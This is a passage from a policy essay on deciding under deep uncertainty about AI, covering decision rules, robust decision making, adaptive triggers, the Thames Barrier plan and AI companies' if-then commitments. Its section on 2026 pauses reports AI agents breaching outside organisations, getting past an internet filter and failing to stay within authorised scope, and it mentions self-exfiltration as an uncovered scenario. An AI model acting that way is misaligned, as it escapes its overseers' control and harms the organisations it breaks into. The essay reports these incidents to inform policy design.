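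A milder version compares each policy's lowest average payoff over the range of odds that her advisers consider reasonable. Between 20 and 85 per cent, the lowest average is 23.0 for the ban and 22.8 for the interim policy, so she would choose the ban. If the pessimistic adviser moved from 20 to 21 per cent, she would switch to the interim policy. The philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) object in *Tough enough?* that such rules give the most extreme opinions too much power. Rules that weigh the worst case against the best have a similar fault, since they leave out every opinion in between.

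Minimax regret is less pessimistic, but adding a policy that nobody would choose can change the result. Suppose an official suggests a ban combined with an enormous emergency programme, worth 100 if the pessimists are right and −100 if they are wrong. Its largest regret is 200, so the minister rejects it. But having it as an option raises the best achievable payoff if the pessimists are right from 40 to 100. The interim policy's largest regret is now 94 and the ban's is still 80, so she switches to the ban. An official who wanted the ban could therefore get it by adding an option he expected the minister to reject.

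The result also depends on how she lists the futures. The interim policy's payoff of 6 already averages a 90% chance of 30 and a 10% chance of −210. If she counts the disaster as a separate future, the interim policy's largest regret jumps to 250 and minimax regret also favours the ban, though the interim policy's expected value is still 48. So although minimax regret needs no probabilities, it supported the interim policy only because somebody had already estimated the chance of disaster and averaged it into the table.

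### Whether anyone can do without probabilities

A Bayesian would say that the minister can't avoid probabilities and should state them openly. The ban has the highest average payoff only if the optimists have less than about a 33 per cent chance of being right. If she chooses it, she acts as if she believed their chance was that low, whether or not she used maximin to decide. The philosopher John Broome, whom Mogensen and Thorstad quote on climate policy, recommends making a best guess at the probabilities and then maximising expected value.

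The usual answer is that a best guess may be a poor guide when the evidence also allows very different estimates. Most people would be uneasy about a policy that is slightly better on the minister's own estimate and terrible on several others she can't rule out. But this answer requires her to say that a policy does badly on "many" of the other estimates, and Mogensen and Thorstad ask how she can count them without bringing probabilities back in.

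Her second table shows the difficulty, because it gives every percentage from 0 to 100 the same weight. If she does that because she thinks each is equally likely to be the correct probability that the optimists are right, then her own probability must be the average, which is 50 per cent. This is an old argument of the statistician Leonard Savage. If he is right, she didn't need the table and could have used even odds from the start to choose the interim policy.

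Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that the minister can measure how much of her range favours a policy without assigning probabilities. Some philosophers think that when the evidence is vague, a reasonable person's opinion should be equally vague, so no single percentage is correct. On this view, her range describes one imprecise opinion rather than a list of candidates, one of which is true.

They aren't sure how persuasive this is, and they point out that writers on deep uncertainty often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that a correct figure exists. The reply also fails when analysts count futures, as they usually do, because exactly one future will happen. An analyst who prefers a policy because it does well in 800 of 1,000 simulated futures is treating all 1,000 much as if they were equally likely. In 1972, Jonathan Rosenhead and two fellow operational researchers pointed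 out that their own measure of robustness gave the same answers as assigning equal probabilities, if every acceptable outcome scored 1 and every other outcome 0.

A policy should only have to be good enough, because choosing the one that is best over the largest share of the odds makes the result depend on how the options are divided. Of the minister's three policies, the interim policy is best over 54 per cent of the range of odds, the ban over 33 per cent and permission over 13 per cent. Suppose her staff offer two versions of the interim policy, one slightly stricter than the other, and each is best over half of that 54 per cent. Each version then scores 27 per cent and the ban wins with 33, although nothing about the ban has changed.

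Mogensen and Thorstad compare this to an election in which two similar candidates split the vote. They suggest treating each set of odds as a voter who may approve of several candidates. If one version of the interim policy is acceptable under a given set of odds, the other usually is too, so the two versions don't take votes from each other. I find this a better defence of "good enough" than the usual appeal to modesty about forecasts. It still depends on the minister's standard. If she sets it so high that only the best policy passes under each set of odds, the vote splits again. Mogensen and Thorstad also argue against defining "good enough" by regret, as many applied studies do.

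None of these arguments shows that people who use the rule make better long-term decisions. Mogensen and Thorstad note that the methods are too new for anyone to have seen their long-run results. Existing evaluations mostly cover how decision-makers use the tools and what they think of them.

### Robust decision making, step by step

Analysts who advise governments often don't apply any of the four rules mechanically. Researchers at RAND developed a procedure called robust decision making, which starts with the policies on offer and asks what would make each of them fail:

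1. Frame the decision. The people involved agree on their goals, the policies to compare, the uncertain factors, and a computer model that connects them.
2. Run each policy through the model hundreds or thousands of times, giving the uncertain factors different values each time.
3. Search the results for the conditions in which each policy misses its goals.
4. Revise the policies to cope with those conditions, and compare what each version gains and gives up.
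5. Look for new futures in which the revised policies fail, and repeat.

In an early study, published in 2000, David Robalino and Robert Lempert examined whether governments that tax carbon should also subsidise clean technology. In their model, thousands of decisions by energy users determined how fast new technology spread. Users learned from each other's experience, and the technology could get cheaper as more of them adopted it. The model had 30 uncertain inputs, and a search program picked 1,611 combinations of input values, as different from each other as possible. Every combination had to reproduce the economic growth and energy use of 1950 to 2000, but projected emissions for the middle of this century still differed by up to a factor of ten.

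Taxes alone, and taxes combined with subsidies, consistently beat subsidies alone or doing nothing. The combination had lower regret than taxes alone unless climate damage was small or users had little to gain from each other's experience, and in those cases its regret was only slightly higher. Robalino and Lempert then used the program to search the inputs they had ignored for a future that would overturn this result, and found no plausible one.

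Before that final check, they had used the simulation results to map which beliefs would favour each policy, and this was the only step that used probabilities. A legislator who expected serious climate damage could use the map to see which policy her beliefs favoured, without persuading anyone else to share them. The minister did something similar on a small scale when she found that the interim policy is best if the optimists' chance of being right is between 33 and 87 per cent. To reject that policy, someone would have to believe that the chance lies outside that range.

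Changing many factors at once also lets analysts find problems that arise only in combination. An analyst who varied one factor at a time would miss, for example, that the interim policy can beat the ban when the evidence is unreliable or when there is a risk of disaster, but not always when both are true.

Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, thinks philosophers have paid too much attention to the choice of decision rule and too little to the first step, drawing up the table of policies, futures and payoffs. Much of the hard work lies in this step, and decision theory offers little advice on how to do it. The deeper the uncertainty, he argues, the more of the difficulty lies in setting up the problem.

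One of his examples is a simplified study of the reservoirs that supply Boston. Analysts usually start with a detailed climate forecast and look for a plan to match. In this study they started with the existing reservoirs and the goal of meeting demand in full in 95 per cent of years, then worked out which combinations of temperature and rainfall would make the reservoirs miss it. Climate scientists then only had to estimate the chance that the region would become too dry for those reservoirs, rather than forecast everything about its weather.

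The same approach would spare the minister much of the argument about AI timelines. To decide about the regulator that takes five years to set up, she only needs to know how likely AI is to automate most research in the next five years, not whether it will do so by 2050 or by 2098. Her advisers may still disagree about that likelihood, but it is a narrower question.

She would lose some detail, because "too dry" in the Boston study covers both a system that meets demand in 90 per cent of years and one that meets it in 30 per cent. Small changes in the set-up can also change the result. Helgeson describes a study of four reservoirs in Vietnam, whose operators had to balance hydropower, irrigation and flood protection for Hanoi. The researchers judged each operating plan by its tenth-worst result in 1,000 simulations. When they defined the goals slightly differently, they got significantly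 different shortlists of plans.

### Water planning in southern California

Water agencies have used robust decision making more than most public bodies. They build pipes and treatment plants that last for decades, and they can't be sure how much rain will fall or how many customers they will have.

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency, east of Los Angeles, was one of the first to compare policies without agreed probabilities. At the time it served 800,000 people and might have to supply another 300,000 by 2025. It got 56 per cent of its water from the ground and imported 32 per cent, so it was exposed both to local drought and to shortages elsewhere. RAND researchers modelled its monthly supply and demand, then tested its 2005 plan and nine adaptive strategies against different climates and planning assumptions, to help it decide whether to invest now or later.

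A demonstration study of California's South Coast region by David Groves and Robert Lempert, described by Helgeson, shows how analysts find the conditions in which a plan fails. Groves and Lempert compared 24 strategies, each a different mix of new water supplies and efficiency improvements, and took as their base case the one that looked best on the state's own demand forecast. They sampled 500 combinations of values for the model's 16 uncertain inputs and simulated the years 2000 to 2030 for each. They counted the base case as a failure whenever another strategy cost less by more than a set amount.

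A program then searched for simple descriptions of the failures, and the researchers chose two. In "Soft Landing", demand grows less than expected and the region pays for water it doesn't need. In "Rapid Growth", the region has built too little. Just three of the sixteen inputs define both scenarios: population growth, the cost of efficiency measures, and how much water people save without being asked. With so few inputs, planners can remember the scenarios and discuss how likely each one is.

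But the stories are only rough summaries. Together they cover 75 per cent of the failures, so a quarter happened under conditions that the planners would have thought safe. The base case also succeeded in 39 per cent of the "Rapid Growth" simulations. The program can find more accurate descriptions, but they are more complicated, so the researchers had to decide how much accuracy to give up for simplicity.

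They made other judgements before the program ran. Experts set the highest and lowest value for each input, and Helgeson explains that an input with a wide range is more likely to show up as a cause of failure, partly because the simulations vary it more. The definition of failure depended on the other 23 strategies, so adding a cheaper one could have turned some successes into failures, just as the emergency programme changed the minister's regrets. The two stories describe how one favoured plan fails, so a planner who wanted a fair comparison would have to repeat the search with other plans as the base case. This is one reason the procedure has so many rounds.

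RAND's *Addressing Climate Change in Local Water Agency Plans* describes a test of the El Dorado Irrigation District's long-term plan in just over 50 futures. According to *Developing Key Indicators for Adaptive Water Planning*, the much larger Metropolitan Water District of Southern California ran its planning model through many thousands. Running more simulations gives planners a finer picture of the range they chose to examine, but it doesn't show whether that range was wide enough.

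### Stress tests of AI policy

Existing software could run AI policies through tens of thousands of simulated futures in the same way. Some people have proposed this, but no such study seems to exist yet. The closest work is Gan's model of how an AI company might divide its computing power. It calculates when a plan fails, but it covers only one company and a few inputs, and many of its numbers come from a single group of forecasters.

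A full model would be difficult to build. Robalino and Lempert could discard any simulated future that didn't reproduce fifty years of economic history, but there is no comparable record for transformative AI. The modellers would also have to write equations for how AI research speeds itself up and how quickly companies adopt the results, the two questions on which the minister's advisers disagree. It would be useful to include both sides' equations and see which policies work under each, but the modellers couldn't tell from the simulations which equations were right. If every think tank used the same model, they would all make the same mistakes.

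Most of the work on AI so far relies on writing and discussion instead. In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the AI Futures Project (the group behind *AI 2027*) asks anyone with a proposal to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better. At each stage, the writer should ask what happens next and whether everyone in the story is acting in their own interests. The group tried this on its own plan for the United States and China to agree to pause AI development before AI could outperform the best human programmers. While writing the story, it noticed that neither country could check whether the other had stopped, because much of the technology for doing so didn't exist. It then added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop that technology.

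Finding that problem required no computer model, and the minister's staff could do the same exercise in a week. The test is less reliable for rejecting policies, because whether a policy passes can depend on who writes the story. The group's example is a law that makes AI companies liable for the harm they cause. In a story like *AI 2027*, a company two months ahead of a Chinese rival has to decide whether to keep using an AI it doesn't trust, and liability does little to help. But the group concedes that someone who worries mainly about criminals misusing AI would write a different story, in which courts still work and liability makes companies more careful.

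The AI Futures Project acknowledges that writers using its method can become too attached to one scenario, and that people tend to think an event more likely once they have imagined it in detail. To counter this, it writes many scenarios with different starting points. One reader raised another problem in the comments, that political leaders don't always follow their interests and may react more strongly to an insult than to a change in the balance of power.

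Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, examines what happens after prevention fails. AI companies' safety policies mostly describe what each company will do about its own models. They don't cover, say, a cyberattack that disables the safety systems of a biology laboratory, where the AI company, the laboratory and the government would all have to act at once. He proposes a public registry of such scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each state in advance what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. Officials would compare the plans to find gaps.

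Mengesha recommends robust decision making as the way to think about the problem, but he runs no model and tests no policy. His main evidence comes from experiments in which groups of people had to contribute money to avoid a simulated climate catastrophe. When they didn't know where the danger point was, they stopped contributing enough, even though they understood the stakes. He attributes this to uncertainty about what the others would do. A registry could reduce that uncertainty, but not the uncertainty about where the danger point is, so it might help less than the experiments suggest.

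He also expects that some organisations would file impressive plans they did not intend to carry out, and that officials might take a full registry as proof that the country was prepared. He suggests bonds that a company would forfeit if it failed to act as promised. These could backfire by giving companies a reason to promise action only in circumstances they never expect to meet.

Other work on AI policy is further from a stress test. Xavier wants governments to track AI capabilities, apply stricter controls to riskier uses and revise both as they learn, so that public services don't depend on one forecast for 2030. He doesn't simulate how this policymaking framework would perform. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) reports a two-round survey of 29 European AI experts, held in mid-2024, on whether the EU's AI rules would remain suitable as the technology changed. The researchers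 looked for disagreements among the experts rather than consensus. They didn't build a model either, but anyone who does will need a list of disagreements like theirs to decide which futures to include.

The range of chances an analyst decides to test can determine the result. At even odds, the interim policy beats the ban as long as the chance of disaster while waiting, if the pessimists are right, is below 25 per cent. Two analysts with the same knowledge of AI can therefore report different results. One who tests chances from 0 to 20 per cent will find that the interim policy wins in every future, while one who tests from 0 to 50 per cent will find that it loses in half of them.

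Even two analysts who agree on the range can disagree about how to space the futures within it. Suppose both think AI will take between 1 and 50 years to automate research, and both test a regulator that needs five years to set up. The first spaces her futures evenly by date and finds that the regulator would be ready too late in 8 per cent of them. The second spaces his evenly by speed, from 2 per cent of the remaining work a year to 100 per cent, which covers the same dates. He finds that the regulator would be ready too late in 82 per cent. If they reported only that they had tested a thousand plausible futures, the minister could not tell why their results differed.

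She can protect herself by asking each adviser to set the limits and the spacing before anyone runs the model, and by publishing each version's results separately. If the interim policy does well in both versions, she has a good reason to adopt it. If it does well only in the optimist's version, she knows which assumption her advisers need to argue about.

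## Setting the signals that change the policy

The minister should decide in advance what would end an interim policy. Otherwise her advisers will argue again over every new AI model, and anyone who likes the present policy can always ask for another study. In an adaptive policy, she chooses signposts, which are measurements that show which future is arriving. She gives each signpost a trigger, the value at which a prepared change begins. The trigger has to leave enough time for the change to take effect, which for AI may mean acting while the danger still looks remote.

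### Planning around the point where a measure fails

In *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) begin by identifying the conditions under which each measure would stop meeting its objectives, which they call an adaptation tipping point. The date when those conditions arrive is the measure's sell-by date. Suppose a dike can cope with half a metre of sea-level rise. That limit is the same in every scenario, but the sell-by date might be 2070 if the sea rises quickly and 2130 if it rises slowly. Engineers can therefore agree on the limit even if they disagree about how fast the sea will rise. A rough estimate of the date is enough, such as "in about fifty years, at the earliest forty and at the latest sixty".

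The method has eight steps before anyone starts work:

1. Define success in measurable terms and list the main uncertainties.
2. Compare the present situation and the possible futures with that definition, to find where existing policy falls short.
3. List measures that could help.
4. Estimate each measure's sell-by date in each scenario, and drop the measures that don't work.
5. Join the rest into pathways, in which a new measure starts when the previous one can no longer do the job.
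6. Pick a few preferred pathways that reflect different views of what matters.
7. Choose signposts and triggers, and prepare the actions that will keep each pathway on course.
8. Write a plan that separates what to do now, what to do now to keep later measures possible, and what can wait.

The pathways are drawn like a metro map, with a terminus where a measure fails and transfer stations where planners can switch to another. In one invented example, the current policy starts to miss its targets after four years, and four measures could replace it. Measures A and D work for a century in every scenario. Measure B lasts about five years. Measure C lasts the century unless scenario X occurs, in which case planners have to switch to one of the others. A planner who thinks X is unlikely might reasonably choose C if it is cheap, as long as she watches for X and keeps the option to switch.

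The minister could draw a similar map for AI in laboratories. A reporting rule might be enough until AI systems run whole experiments without anyone checking them. Inspections might then be enough until more laboratories use the systems than her inspectors can visit, and after that she would need to require licences. Her optimistic and pessimistic advisers would disagree widely about when each change would be needed, but they might agree on the order.

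The researchers tested the method on the IJsselmeer, a lake that stores fresh water for much of the Netherlands. They defined success as a hundred years with no floods, no damage to nature, and water shortages at most once every ten years. The current plan would probably last about thirty years, and modest improvements would add another ten. After that, the Dutch could let the lake rise with the sea and raise the dikes around it, or hold the lake at its present level and build very large pumps. Choosing the pumps would rule out raising the lake to store extra water for droughts. A government that planned for floods and droughts separately might buy the pumps before noticing this conflict.

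Haasnoot and colleagues present the case as an illustration with many simplifications. They also repeat an older warning that following one plan over time can't prove a planning method works unless a rival plan runs alongside it.

A tipping point is the point at which the present measure fails. The trigger for the next measure has to come earlier, by at least that measure's lead time. Planners can shorten the lead time by completing the studies, the engineering design and the political and financial groundwork before the trigger is reached and keeping the results ready for use, as Walker recommends.

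### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

London has used a plan of this kind since 2012. The Thames Barrier, together with 330 kilometres of walls, embankments and smaller gates, protects 1.42 million people and £321 billion of homes. Walls upstream of the barrier hold back ordinary high tides, so operators close the gates only when they expect a tide that would overtop those walls. Each closure raises upkeep costs, interrupts shipping and leaves less time for maintenance. The Environment Agency therefore aims to keep closures to an average of 50 a year (*Thames Estuary 2100*, 2021).

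The Agency monitors ten indicators:

- sea level, extreme water levels and river flows, which it uses to update its flood models and the heights of its defences
- the condition of the defences and the operation of the barrier, which show how well the plan is working
- how many people and buildings the plan covers, along with local infrastructure and policy
- where the river is wearing away its bed and banks, and where it is silting up
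- how much habitat there is for wildlife
- what the estuary is worth to trade, culture and social life
- how the public and local organisations feel about the risk of flooding

The Environment Agency reviews the signals every five years and updates its whole flood defence plan every ten, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*. If the sea rises faster than expected, the engineers keep the planned wall heights and bring forward the dates. They switch to a different pathway only if the projections change a great deal.

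The first full review moved several dates, which the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists:

| Step | 2012 plan | Updated plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raise defences downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise defences upstream of the barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Decide how to replace or upgrade the barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the chosen option working | 2070 | 2070 |

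The sea level at Southend, near the mouth of the estuary, rose by an average of 1.4 millimetres a year between 1911 and 2018, but by 3.6 millimetres a year after 1990. The UK government concluded that the plan was still on the right pathway and needed to move along it faster.

The Agency had also allowed too little time for its own procedures. It brought the barrier decision forward by ten years to leave time for planning and approval, and it now allows 10 to 15 years to plan the downstream work instead of 5. The 2012 plan favoured two options for the barrier, but the review found that the costs and benefits of all the options had become much closer. The Agency therefore kept them all open and will reassess them by 2030.

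Some of the indicators worked badly. River flows seemed to be rising, but they vary so much from year to year that the Agency couldn't tell whether the change was real. It cancelled its survey of public attitudes because of the pandemic. It had projected a loss of 1,200 hectares of tidal habitat by 2105, then found that the figure should have been 598. The plan survived these faults because no major date depended on any one of these indicators alone.

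In August 2026, The Greenwich Wire (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that senior Agency officials had told ministers the barrier may need replacing between 2050 and 2060, because its gates close more often than expected. A new barrier could take 30 years to build and would cost at least £20 billion. At that pace, ministers would have to decide between 2020 and 2030 to have it ready in time, but the plan schedules the decision for 2040. If they chose a design at the end of 2026 and the work took the full 30 years, London would have its new barrier in 2056. Thirty years is a plausible estimate, since the existing barrier opened in 1984, 31 years after the flood that led to it.

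The walls upstream have a similar problem. In *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner*, Rosanes repeats the newspaper's figure that closures will reach 50 a year by 2035, 15 years before the deadline for raising those walls. He adds that some people in the Agency doubt the walls can feasibly be raised, because so many landowners are involved. The barrier already closed 50 times in the winter of 2013–14. The Agency was right not to treat that as a trigger, since its limit is an average and one stormy winter does little to predict the next. But an average takes several years to reveal a change.

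These dates come from officials speaking to a newspaper, and the published plan still has the present barrier lasting until 2070. If the officials are right, the monitoring worked, because it revealed the problem at least 24 years before the barrier is likely to need replacing. Ministers still have to find £20 billion for a new barrier that will open after they have all left office.

### How far below the danger level to set a trigger

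The Thames planners at least have a signpost that moves slowly. At 3.6 millimetres a year, the sea would rise by only 11 centimetres in the 30 years it takes to build a barrier. The best-known measure of AI capability moves much faster. METR's time horizon is the length of the tasks, measured by how long they take a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. Most of the tasks involve software. Three estimates of how quickly it doubles are in use:

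- 207 days, or about seven months, is METR's long-run trend for models released between 2019 and 2025.
- Four months is a more recent estimate. The UK AI Security Institute gives 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), for a stricter version of METR's measure in which the model must succeed four times out of five. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) also gives roughly four months.
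- 89 days is METR's own figure for the period since 2024, in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

If a capability doubles every *T* months and a rule takes *L* months to come into force, the capability grows by a factor of 2^(*L*/*T*) in the meantime. So a minister has to set the trigger below the danger level by the same factor.

Suppose her advisers agree that AI systems become dangerous in a laboratory once their time horizon reaches 160 hours, about a month of skilled work. This threshold is invented, unlike the growth factors. She might have to pass a new law, which would take 24 months to have any effect, or she might already have the powers she needs and be able to use them within 3 months.

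| Doubling time | Growth in 24 months | Trigger for a 24-month rule | Growth in 3 months | Trigger for a 3-month rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 207 days | 12 times | 14 hours | 1.4 times | 120 hours |
| 4 months | 64 times | 2.5 hours | 1.7 times | 95 hours |
| 89 days | 290 times | 33 minutes | 2 times | 80 hours |

AI models have already passed all three triggers for the 24-month rule. METR put the time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 60 minutes, GPT-5 at 214 minutes in August 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours in March 2026. A minister who trusted the long-run trend would have waited for a 14-hour horizon, started work on the rule in March 2026 and finished it in March 2028. But if the horizon has been doubling every four months from 16 hours, it will reach 160 hours around April 2027, eleven months before her rule is ready.

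With powers already in place, she hardly needs to know which trend is right. The highest of the three triggers is about 25 times the lowest for a 24-month rule, but only 1.5 times the lowest for a 3-month rule. Her advisers could all accept a trigger of 80 hours, which is early enough for all of them, while still disagreeing about the speed of AI. Shortening the lead time may therefore help her more than another year of arguing about forecasts.

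She can easily lose this advantage by measuring too rarely. If she tests models once a year, one might pass the trigger the day after a test, and she would find out a year later. Her real lead time would be 15 months, in which a capability that doubles every four months grows 13-fold. With monthly tests, the capability would only about double.

A trigger is no use for slow projects. The regulator that takes five years to set up would need a trigger 450 times below the danger level even on the long-run trend, and about 33,000 times below it if capability doubles every four months. At that distance, she could learn almost nothing about the danger from the signpost. She has to use the evidence she has now to decide whether to start setting up the regulator.

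A low trigger also causes false alarms. If she starts restricting laboratories at 2.5 hours and progress then stalls at 10, she will have imposed the rule's burdens for nothing. She could instead use two triggers. Officials would draft the rule, train inspectors and ask the legislature for the powers at the lower trigger, and start using those powers at the higher one. A false alarm at the lower trigger would waste some salaries, and a later government could dismiss the inspectors. Somebody might still misuse the new powers, so the legislature should say what they are for.

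All of this assumes that the capability grows at a steady rate. If AI speeds up AI research, as some of her advisers expect, the capability could grow more in the last three months than the table shows.

### When a signpost stops working

The minister's 80-hour trigger is hard to use because nobody can yet reliably measure an 80-hour time horizon. Models have become too good for METR's current tasks, and in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks. A government that needs 24 months to respond should therefore have acted already, while one that needs 3 months has to wait for a measurement that METR can't yet provide.

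The readings below the ceiling aren't exact either. In March 2026, METR corrected its statistical model, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. With a four-month doubling time, an error of that size equals less than six weeks of progress, so it matters little to a minister who has allowed a sensible margin. But lower recent values make the recent trend less steep, so the doubling time since 2024 is probably a little longer than 89 days.

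METR's results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more troubling. METR produced three incompatible estimates for the model in 2026, and it describes its June figures as not robust. If the trigger lay between the lowest and highest estimates, two officials could each cite a METR estimate and honestly disagree about whether the model had passed it.

Longer tasks would raise the ceiling, but they are expensive because evaluators have to measure how long each one takes a skilled person. If three people attempted each of 50 tasks, and each attempt took 160 hours, evaluators would have to pay for 24,000 hours of work, or about twelve years of one person's time. Models would keep improving in the meantime, so whoever relies on this signpost has to fund the next version before the current one fails. Mengesha warns that indicators without continuous funding become occasional check-ins that give no early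 warning.

The minister can guard against this by using several signposts, as the Thames planners do, and by deciding beforehand what happens when one fails. She might rule that officials treat a model as above the lower trigger if evaluators can no longer tell whether it is below. This is reasonable at the lower trigger, where the response is only preparation. It would be much harsher at the higher one, where laboratories would face restrictions because a test no longer works. But if an unreadable signpost counted as safe, a company could exploit the rule by withholding the data that evaluators need.

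Mengesha points out that false alarms damage a trigger's credibility and lead to pressure for looser standards, while missed alarms let harm build up unnoticed. He thinks these risks are one reason companies prefer to keep their triggers vague.

### AI companies' if-then commitments

Several AI companies already have policies with triggers. Holden Karnofsky set out the idea in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. A company promises that if one of its models gains a specified dangerous ability, it will have specified protections in place, and will delay releasing or developing the model if they aren't ready. For example, a company might promise strict security for any model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon. People who disagree about when such a model will exist, or whether it ever will, can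 still support the promise, which requires little of the company if no such model is ever built.

Anthropic has AI Safety Levels, OpenAI has "High" and "Critical" levels of risk, and Google DeepMind has Critical Capability Levels. Mengesha credits these policies with clear internal triggers, named decision-makers and firm commitments to halt or withhold a model if the safeguards are missing. That description is now out of date. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards. As Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors. No trigger or incident preceded the change. Competition had made it harder for Anthropic to keep a promise that was easy to make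 while the danger was distant.

OpenAI's policy is the clearest case of a trigger that worked. In February 2026, the company treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time, as a precaution. On 7 August, it announced that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for the unreleased GPT-6 Astra, and it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stronger controls. On 1 September, it placed Astra at Critical. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

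The first Critical model came seven months after the first High one. A government that had started work on a rule when OpenAI announced the High model, and needed 24 months to complete it, would have finished in February 2028, 17 months after the Critical model.

Most of the other pauses and delays in 2026 followed incidents. OpenAI describes its August training pauses in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic describes its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Press Trust of India covered OpenAI's September pause in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

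| What the company did | What happened first | Trigger or incident |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra (August) | It couldn't rule out Critical cyber capability | Trigger |
| OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August | Its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July | Incident, though the Astra warning also came first |
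| Anthropic halted external cyber tests and paused riskier training for several weeks (August) | Its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests | Incident |
| OpenAI restricted Astra's cyber capabilities (September) | It placed Astra at Critical | Trigger |
| Meta delayed its Muse model (by September) | The company had safety and security concerns | Company's judgement |
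| OpenAI paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models (September) | An agent got past a filter on its internet access | Incident |
| OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | In internal tests, the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope | Test result |

The Associated Press also attributed the September pause to an incident, though a different one. It reported that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites over the summer.

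The triggers mainly affected who could use a model and under what controls, while the incidents stopped training. One likely reason is that the companies had based their triggers on what a model can do, whereas the incidents were failures to contain it. A model well below a dangerous level of biological skill can still break into another company's computers if its developer configures a test badly. One of the cases Mengesha found missing from the policies is also a containment failure, in which a model copies itself out of the laboratory but can't improve itself further.

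A company that stops after a break-in is learning from evidence, as an adaptive policy should, so its response is not necessarily a failure of planning. But a company can learn this way only from harms that start small. If the first serious incident is a pandemic, the pause will come too late. The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is more encouraging because the warning came from tests before any release. The Reuters report *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) describes a worrying test result, not the crossing of a published threshold.

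Companies could turn incidents into triggers by agreeing on the response beforehand. For example, a company might promise that if an agent reaches an outside computer without permission, it will stop that type of training until an independent evaluator has checked the fix. This would also settle when the pause ends. In September, OpenAI promised to resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. It may have applied a strict standard, but outsiders can't check a company's confidence the way they can count how often the Thames Barrier closes.

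### What happened to adaptive management in ecology

Ecologists have been trying to run adaptive policies since the 1970s, and their record is poor. Under adaptive management, officials treat a policy as an experiment. They might allow heavy fishing on one reef and none on another, compare the results, and change the rules for both. Carl Walters, one of the founders of the approach, reviewed its history in *Is Adaptive Management Helping to Solve Fisheries Problems?* (2007). He knew of more than 100 attempts, on subjects from endangered desert fish to the Great Barrier Reef. In most, nobody ever started the experiment, and the handful that did start had serious problems with monitoring.

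Walters blamed institutions more than science. Agencies lacked the money for the extra monitoring, decision-makers were unwilling to admit publicly that they didn't know which policy was best, and many projects had nobody willing to do the long, dull work of organising a complicated programme.

*Adaptive management of biological systems* (Westgate, Likens and Lindenmayer, 2013) reviewed the scientific literature and found 1,336 articles on adaptive management, of which only 61 claimed to put it into practice. Those 61 described 54 projects, most of them short. Only 13 projects had published monitoring data, while the other projects, about three-quarters of the total, had published none that others could check. More projects may have collected such data, because agencies often leave it in internal reports.

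These numbers don't translate directly into a failure rate for AI policy. Walters counted a case as a success only if officials deliberately ran an experiment, and the Thames plan would fail by that standard too, because it leaves no part of London undefended for comparison. The minister can watch a signpost without running an experiment, but she does need what the ecologists lacked: money for monitoring, permission to admit ignorance, and an official who will still be doing the work in year six.

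Mallard duck hunting in North America is the best-known success. In 1995, American officials had four models of how hunting affects the duck population, and experts disagreed about which was right. The officials gave the models equal weight and used all four to set that year's hunting rules. Each spring they count the ducks, give more weight to the models that predicted the count best, and set the rules again. They didn't have to settle the experts' disagreement before acting, and the annual count has gradually reduced it.

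This is unusually easy with ducks because the same officials take the same decision every year, they already pay for the count, and the population can normally recover from a bad season. The minister's intake of doctoral students is fairly similar. She sets it every year, she can measure how much research AI systems complete without help, and she can change the number of places by a few per cent at a time. She could assign a weight to each advisory group's model now and adjust the weights every autumn. She could not learn from a similar series of small mistakes when licensing AI systems for virus research, so there she would have to rely on triggers set well below the point of danger and on powers she already holds.

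## Writing revision into the law

The legislature that gave the minister her existing powers probably did so before anyone had heard of the systems she now has to govern. If she wants her successors to be able to correct her law on laboratory AI, she has to give them the means now, without knowing which part will turn out wrong.

### What each legal tool makes easy to change

| Tool | What becomes easier to change | Who changes it | How fast | If nobody acts |
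| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sunset clause | Whether the law continues | The legislature | On a date fixed in advance | The law ends |
| Mandatory review | Nothing directly, though the evidence is ready | Reviewers report and someone else decides | Often years | The law stays as it is |
| Definition delegated to an agency | A threshold or a list | The agency, usually after consultation | Months to a year or two | The old definition stays |
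| Conditional duty | Whether a duty applies | Whoever certifies that the condition holds | As soon as they certify it | The duty stays as it was |
| Time-limited experiment | The rules for a few participants | The agency that runs it | At the end of the trial, or sooner | The ordinary rules return |

Legislatures often fail to act, so the last column can matter more than the others. A sunset clause helps a law's opponents, who only have to block its renewal, while a mandatory review helps its supporters, who can ignore the report.

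Rules without any of these tools can stay in force after the reasons for them are gone. At a conference described in IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2016), Granger Morgan of Carnegie Mellon University gave the example of cast metal parts. Regulators once required extra metal in them because nobody fully understood casting. Engineers now understand it well, but the requirement remains. Morgan feared that regulators would do the same with 3D-printed parts and lose much of the benefit of printing them.

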